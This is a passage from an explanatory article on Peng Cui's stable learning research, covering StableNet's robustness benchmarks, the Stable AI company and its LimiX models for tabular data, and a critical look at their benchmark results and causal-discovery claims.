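| Condition | Dataset | StableNet | Plain network | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | PACS (four image styles) | 79.66 | 72.93 | 76.06 |
| Unbalanced | VLCS (four photo collections) | 67.99 | 61.54 | 64.54 |
| Unbalanced, flexible | NICO | 59.76 | 51.71 | 57.59 |
| Unbalanced, flexible, adversarial | MNIST-M (digits on backgrounds) | 87.94 | 83.82 | 86.11 |
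| Classic | PACS | 84.69 | 79.90 | 85.15 |
| Classic | VLCS | 77.65 | 72.48 | 76.18 |

StableNet gained four to eight points over the plain network but at most 3.6 over the best rival, and on PACS in the classic condition it scored slightly below the best rival. The digit results are the clearest evidence that weighting works for the intended reason. StableNet's lead over the plain network grew from 0.4 points when the backgrounds were random to 9.4 when one background made up 95% of a digit's training images.

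In 2020, Cui, Yue He and Zheyan Shen released NICO, a collection of real photographs sorted by object and context. It is used to test how well a model recognises a familiar object in unfamiliar surroundings. For StableNet, the team used ten contexts per class, eight for training and two for testing. StableNet's gains were of a similar size on PACS and VLCS, which are a useful check because they were built by researchers outside Cui's group. A larger version of NICO, called NICO++, followed in 2022.

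Other researchers have adopted the approach. *Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning* (2022) uses it for recommendation, and *A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning* (2024) describes StableGNN, which applies it to graph neural networks.

### Large networks and strong baselines

Sample weights affect a model by scaling its errors, and a very large network may make no errors on its training data. If the loss on every image is zero, multiplying it by 0.625 or 2.5 changes nothing. Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton reported in 2019 that weights influenced deep networks early in training but had less effect as training continued, although some standard techniques restored part of the effect. StableNet outperformed the plain network, so its weights had an effect in ResNet-18, the fairly small network used for the photographs, but this is weak evidence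 about much larger networks.

A more general doubt concerns the benchmarks. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training, carefully tuned, matched or beat most methods designed for unfamiliar domains. In the group's first paper, Shen and colleagues had already found only a small advantage on a standard set of office images from four sources. Their method averaged 89.5% accuracy, compared with 88.8% for logistic regression with a simple penalty on its coefficients.

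Cui's group replied in part with a 2023 paper arguing that the usual tests leak information about the test data, because most networks are pretrained on a huge labelled image collection and researchers sometimes choose between versions of a model by their test scores. This criticism is reasonable, and in 2017 Shen and colleagues had refused to use pretrained networks for a similar reason. But it also applies to StableNet, which used pretrained weights in its PACS and VLCS tests. The paper casts doubt on the benchmarks, but it doesn't show that reweighting would outperform other methods on better ones.

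### Cui and Athey's case, and trustworthy AI

In a 2022 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cui and Athey made the general case for stable learning. They argued that causal inference can improve machine learning's predictions wherever stability, explainability and fairness matter. Researchers usually bring it into machine learning for tasks beyond prediction, such as deciding which action to take. Cui and Athey presented stable learning as common ground between the carefully specified models of causal inference and the accurate but opaque models of machine learning. Of their three aims, the experiments above mainly test stability. For explainability, the group offers pictures of what its models respond to. In one example, its model picked out a dog's nose and fur, while ordinary logistic regression picked out the background.

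Cui gave a talk on the article on 3 March 2022 at an online forum organised by Tencent's AI laboratory and research institute. According to the notice on 机器之心, he was also due to join a round table with a legal scholar from Renmin University and a medical AI scientist from Tencent. Its topics were the value of trustworthy AI, the state of explainable AI, the legal requirements for explainable AI, and the relationship between explainability and fairness. In his abstract, Cui presents causal knowledge as a way to make learning algorithms more stable and easier to interpret.

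The notice appeared before the event, so it lists the questions on legal requirements but not his answers. Neither the notice nor the papers discussed here include Cui's views on AI alignment, catastrophic risk or how governments should regulate AI.

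## Stable AI and the LimiX models for tabular data

Stable AI (稳准智能) registered as a company in October 2024, with Cui and his Tsinghua team among its founders, according to 中金在线's *稳准智能连续完成数亿元A轮及A+轮融资 聚焦数据大模型* (2026). By September 2026 he was its chief scientist, according to 新京报's *清华团队结构化数据基础模型LimiX-2登顶国际榜单* (2026), while keeping his post at Tsinghua. The company received 20 million yuan from a Xiong'an technology fund in its angel round, and the investment firm 东方富海 joined the Pre-A round that followed. In November 2026, 中金在线 reported that the company had completed A and A+ rounds worth several hundred million yuan, with CDH Investments among the A+ investors.

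Stable AI's product is LimiX, a family of models for tabular data. Typical applications are predicting equipment failures, forecasting electricity and tuning industrial processes. The company's counts of industrial uses are hard to reconcile. In September 2026, 凤凰网 reported more than 60 real uses and tests on more than 800 public datasets, while 新京报 reported more than 60 clients and tests in more than 3,800 scenarios. According to the November funding report, more than 150 scenarios were under way.

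### The case for a general table model

Hospitals, banks and factories keep much of their data in tables, and they usually train a separate model for each table. They typically use tools such as XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and AutoGluon, which tries many kinds of model and combines the best. Both must be retrained when the table or the question changes. *LimiX* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a report from a project that Xingxuan Zhang and Cui led, proposed a large structured-data model (LDM), a single pretrained model that handles many tables and tasks without retraining.

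They see such models as a third branch of general AI, beside language models and models of the physical world. They object to using a language model because turning a table into text discards the distances between numbers, the physical units and the pattern of missing entries. They cite surveys from 2024 as evidence that language models do poorly on tables, but these surveys provide little evidence about the language models of 2026. A current language model can also write and run a program that trains XGBoost on the table. Neither of the two main LimiX reports includes a language model in its comparisons, so this part of their case remains untested.

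Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues had already shown in 2022, with TabPFN, that a network trained on artificial tables could make predictions on a new table without further training. The LimiX team's main change was to train the model to predict any column, whereas TabPFN predicts one chosen target.

### Artificial tables and hidden cells

Companies rarely publish their tables, so the team generates its training data. Each artificial table comes from a structural causal model (SCM), a set of equations on a graph of arrows that says how each variable is produced from its causes. A program draws a random graph, fills in the variables that have no causes with random numbers, and then works along the arrows using

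Xᵢ = f({gᵢⱼ(Xⱼ)}, εᵢ)

Here the Xⱼ are the direct causes of Xᵢ, each gᵢⱼ is a randomly chosen function, f combines the results and εᵢ is noise. In the 2025 version, the functions were small neural networks, convolutions and decision trees. The program keeps only some of the variables as columns, so a training table can be missing some causes of the variables it includes.

During training, the team hides between 10% and 40% of the cells in some rows, and the model learns to predict them from the remaining cells and from a set of complete rows called the context. The hidden cells change each time because a model that only predicted the last column would not learn how the other columns depend on each other. Zhang, Ren and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the correct predictions for every possible set of hidden cells of a given size together determine the joint distribution of the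 columns.

Suppose a factory has records of six machines:

| Machine | Temperature (°C) | Vibration (mm/s) | Fault within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2 | No |
| B | 65 | 3 | No |
| C | 85 | 7 | Yes |
| D | 90 | 8 | Yes |
| E | 88 | 7 | ? |
| F | 62 | ? | ? |

Machines A to D are the context. To predict whether E will fail, LimiX first turns every cell into an embedding and adds a code that identifies the column. A special embedding marks each unknown cell. The model then applies attention, which updates each embedding with a weighted mix of others. The weights depend on dot products between the embeddings. Attention across rows compares E's temperature with those of A to D, while attention across columns combines it with E's vibration. The 16-million-parameter model repeats this in 12 blocks, each with two passes across columns and one across rows.

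The effect resembles a weighted vote, although the real computation is more complicated. If the weights on A, B, C and D for machine E are 0.05, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.4, the probability of a fault is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The model predicts F's missing vibration in the same way. F is about as warm as A and B, so the weights might be 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, which gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.05 × 7 + 0.05 × 8 = 2.85 mm/s. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed throughout. If the factory adds a machine to the context, the next prediction uses it.

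### The first models

The team released two models in 2025, LimiX-16M with 16 million parameters and LimiX-2M with 2 million. It tested them on 11 collections of datasets, leaving out tables with more than 50,000 training rows. The scores below are AUC for classification and R² for regression (predicting a number). For a yes-or-no question, AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. R² is the share of the variation that the model explains.

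| Benchmark | LimiX-16M | LimiX-2M | AutoGluon | TabPFN-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Classification (AUC)* | | | | |
| BCCO | 0.871 | 0.858 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| TALENT | 0.903 | 0.897 | 0.891 | 0.895 |
| OpenML-CC18 | 0.939 | 0.936 | 0.932 | 0.929 |
| TabArena | 0.849 | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.838 |
| PFN | 0.923 | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.910 |
| TabZilla | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.929 |
| *Regression (R²)* | | | | |
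| BCCO | 0.794 | 0.785 | 0.781 | 0.772 |
| TALENT | 0.735 | 0.721 | 0.722 | 0.695 |
| CTR23 | 0.745 | 0.730 | 0.725 | 0.716 |
| PFN | 0.692 | 0.696 | 0.677 | 0.676 |
| TabArena | 0.796 | 0.788 | 0.791 | 0.777 |

LimiX-16M beat both rivals on all 11. Its largest lead over AutoGluon, 0.025, was on BCCO classification, which the LimiX team built, and its smallest, 0.005, was on the two halves of TabArena. AutoGluon also had only ten minutes per dataset to search for a good model. In TabArena's published results, where it gets four hours, AutoGluon 1.4 scores well ahead of the 2025 LimiX. The longer time limit probably explains part of the difference, though the choice of datasets and the settings for LimiX may also have differed.

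To test how well models fill in missing values, the team hid 5% of the test cells in seven datasets. LimiX-16M had the lowest error on all seven, ahead of methods that have to be fitted to each table.

*LimiX-2M* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the smaller model does so well. Cui is the corresponding author, and the paper discloses that some of its authors belong to Stable AI. TabPFN-v2 turns a number x into the list xw + b, where w and b are fixed lists, so the embeddings of all numbers lie on one straight line, however long the lists are. As a result, much of the network's capacity goes unused. When the researchers compressed the inputs to TabPFN-v2's internal modules from 192 dimensions to 50, its AUC fell only from 0.918 to 0.914.

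LimiX-2M instead passes each number through several bell curves centred on different values. With centres at −1, 0 and 1 and a width of 1, the number 0 becomes (0.61, 1, 0.61) and the number 2 becomes (0.01, 0.14, 0.61). The model also applies attention across rows before columns, which helps because a temperature of 88 means little until the model compares it with the other machines' temperatures.

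The 2025 report describes all the models as open under the Apache 2.0 licence. Stable AI's later model card, *LimiX-2M*, puts the code under that licence but requires the company's permission for commercial use of the trained model.

### Results under distribution shift

A model can score well on these benchmarks without being robust to distribution shift, the problem stable learning is meant to solve. The 2025 report tested robustness separately on ten datasets from TableShift, a benchmark by Josh Gardner, Zoran Popovic and Ludwig Schmidt. In such a test, a model might learn from one hospital's patients and make predictions for another's.

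| Model | AUC, same distribution | AUC, shifted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-16M | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.042 |
| TabICL | 0.847 | 0.799 | 0.048 |
| AutoGluon | 0.842 | 0.797 | 0.045 |
| TabPFN-v2 | 0.841 | 0.797 | 0.044 |
| XGBoost | 0.830 | 0.783 | 0.047 |

LimiX-16M had the best average on the shifted data, but the shift reduced its accuracy nearly as much as it did the other models'. It led AutoGluon by 0.009 on the shifted data, but it already led by 0.006 without any shift. Zhang, Ren and colleagues suggest that causal training data and hidden-cell prediction lead the model to capture robust causal relationships. The test cannot confirm this, because the models differ in many other ways. A better test would be to train the same network on tables generated without causal structure and compare the drops in accuracy.

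LimiX also lacks proofs like those for sample reweighting, which show when a model will ignore unstable features. The report on its successor includes no tests under distribution shift.

### LimiX-2

The company released LimiX-2, which has 400 million parameters, on 16 September 2026. LimiX-2M, despite its similar name, is the small model of the first generation. 凤凰网 reported that LimiX-2 had Elo scores of 1935 on TabArena, 1432 on BCCO and 1506 on TALENT, the highest on each. The LimiX team's technical report, *LimiX-2* (2026), gives slightly higher scores of 1963, 1439 and 1510.

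Elo, a rating system from chess, turns wins and losses between pairs of models into scores on one scale. On these benchmarks, the score of a random forest, an older method based on decision trees, is fixed at 1000. A lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). The table compares LimiX-2's score with the published TabArena scores that the team used in September 2026.

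| Model | TabArena Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | 1963 | 1880–2100 |
| TabFM+ | 1816 | 1732–1927 |
| AutoGluon 1.6 (four hours, non-commercial) | 1787 | 1728–1888 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1631 | 1582–1700 |
| AutoGluon 1.4 (four hours) | 1479 | 1433–1523 |
| LimiX (2025) | 1344 | 1288–1416 |

LimiX-2's lead of 147 points over TabFM+ implies a win rate of 70%, close to the 68.6% the team measured. The two models' intervals overlap slightly because TabArena has only 51 datasets, but the win rate suggests that the lead is real. LimiX-2 also beat its nearest rival on 60% of the tasks in TALENT and 63% of those in BCCO.

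The TabArena result is the most convincing of the three. TabArena's creators include Nick Erickson, the first author of the AutoGluon paper, and Frank Hutter, one of the creators of TabPFN, so the benchmark comes partly from LimiX's competitors. The LimiX team ran its own model, but it followed TabArena's official procedure and used already published scores for the other models. Si-Yang Liu, Han-Jia Ye and colleagues created TALENT, and the LimiX team created BCCO. On both, the LimiX team also ran the rival models itself, mostly with default settings.

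Model size explains only part of the improvement. The team trained six versions of LimiX-2, from 12.5 million to 406 million parameters, and found that each doubling in size added about 46 Elo points on TabArena. The smallest, which is smaller than LimiX-16M, scored 1823, and the largest scored 2069. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the table, because adding the other versions to the pool raised them, but that effect can't easily explain the gap between 1823 and the 2025 model's 1344. The new design and training data probably account for much of the gain. LimiX-2 has separate pathways for the features and the target, and its generator covers more kinds of graph and function, including periodic ones.

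### Prediction and knowledge of causes

At the launch, Cui said that the team would keep improving the model's understanding of causal relationships between variables, and would help AI move "from prediction to decision-making" (从预测走向决策). To test whether LimiX-2 captures causal relationships, the team had it predict each variable in turn and recorded its attention to each of the others. They counted pairs with attention above a threshold as linked, then compared these links with the known causal graph.

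An F1 score of 1 means that a method found every true link and no false ones. LimiX-2 scored 0.714 on Sachs (signalling between proteins), 0.862 on UF (a food production process) and 0.701 on Causal Chamber (a laboratory light tunnel). The best methods designed for causal discovery scored 0.640, 0.604 and 0.667 respectively. LimiX-2 also had the highest F1 score on three other datasets.

The size of LimiX-2's lead varies by dataset. Judging from the scores on Sachs, LimiX-2 found 10 true links and made 8 errors, counting both missed and false links, while PC, a standard method, found 8 and made 9. On Causal Chamber, the LiNGAM method made 21 errors, fewer than LimiX-2's 23. The lead is much clearer on UF, where LimiX-2 made 26 errors and the best dedicated method made 72.

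These links have no direction. A method that finds a link between temperature and vibration gets full credit whether heat causes vibration or vibration causes heat. The test therefore supports a claim about which variables are directly connected, but not about which are causes.

Training on tables with known causes does not remove this difficulty. Zhang, Ren and colleagues write the ideal prediction as an average over all the causal models S that could have produced the table:

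p(new row | table) = ∫ p(new row | S) p(S | table) dS

Two different causal models can fit a table equally well. Let X be temperature and Y vibration, both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. In one model temperature causes vibration, so Y = 0.8X + noise, and in the other vibration causes temperature, so X = 0.8Y + noise. If X, Y and the noise all follow bell curves, and the noise has variance 0.36, both models produce the same joint distribution of X and Y, with a correlation of 0.8. For a machine with X = 1, both predict Y = 0.8.

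The two models differ only in what they predict if someone intervenes. Cooling the machine by one unit reduces vibration by 0.8 in the first model and has no effect in the second. More rows cannot show which is right. If the generator produced both kinds of model equally often, the ideal predictor would still give each a probability of one half after a million rows. If the generator produced one kind more often, the predictor would give that kind a higher probability because of the generator's settings, not the factory's data.

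Some tables contain clues to causal direction. LiNGAM, for instance, infers direction from noise that is not bell-shaped. But such clues are reliable only if the real process has the form the method assumes. An unmeasured common cause, such as a heavy workload that raises both temperature and vibration, can make the method give the wrong answer. The launch article in 凤凰网 describes LimiX-2's joint modelling as a statistical basis for finding causal links when combined with causal assumptions.

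A factory deciding whether to install cooling needs to know what effect the cooling would have. Neither the prediction benchmarks nor the test of links measures this. To test it, researchers would have to use the model to forecast the result of a deliberate change, make the change, and compare the forecast with the actual result.
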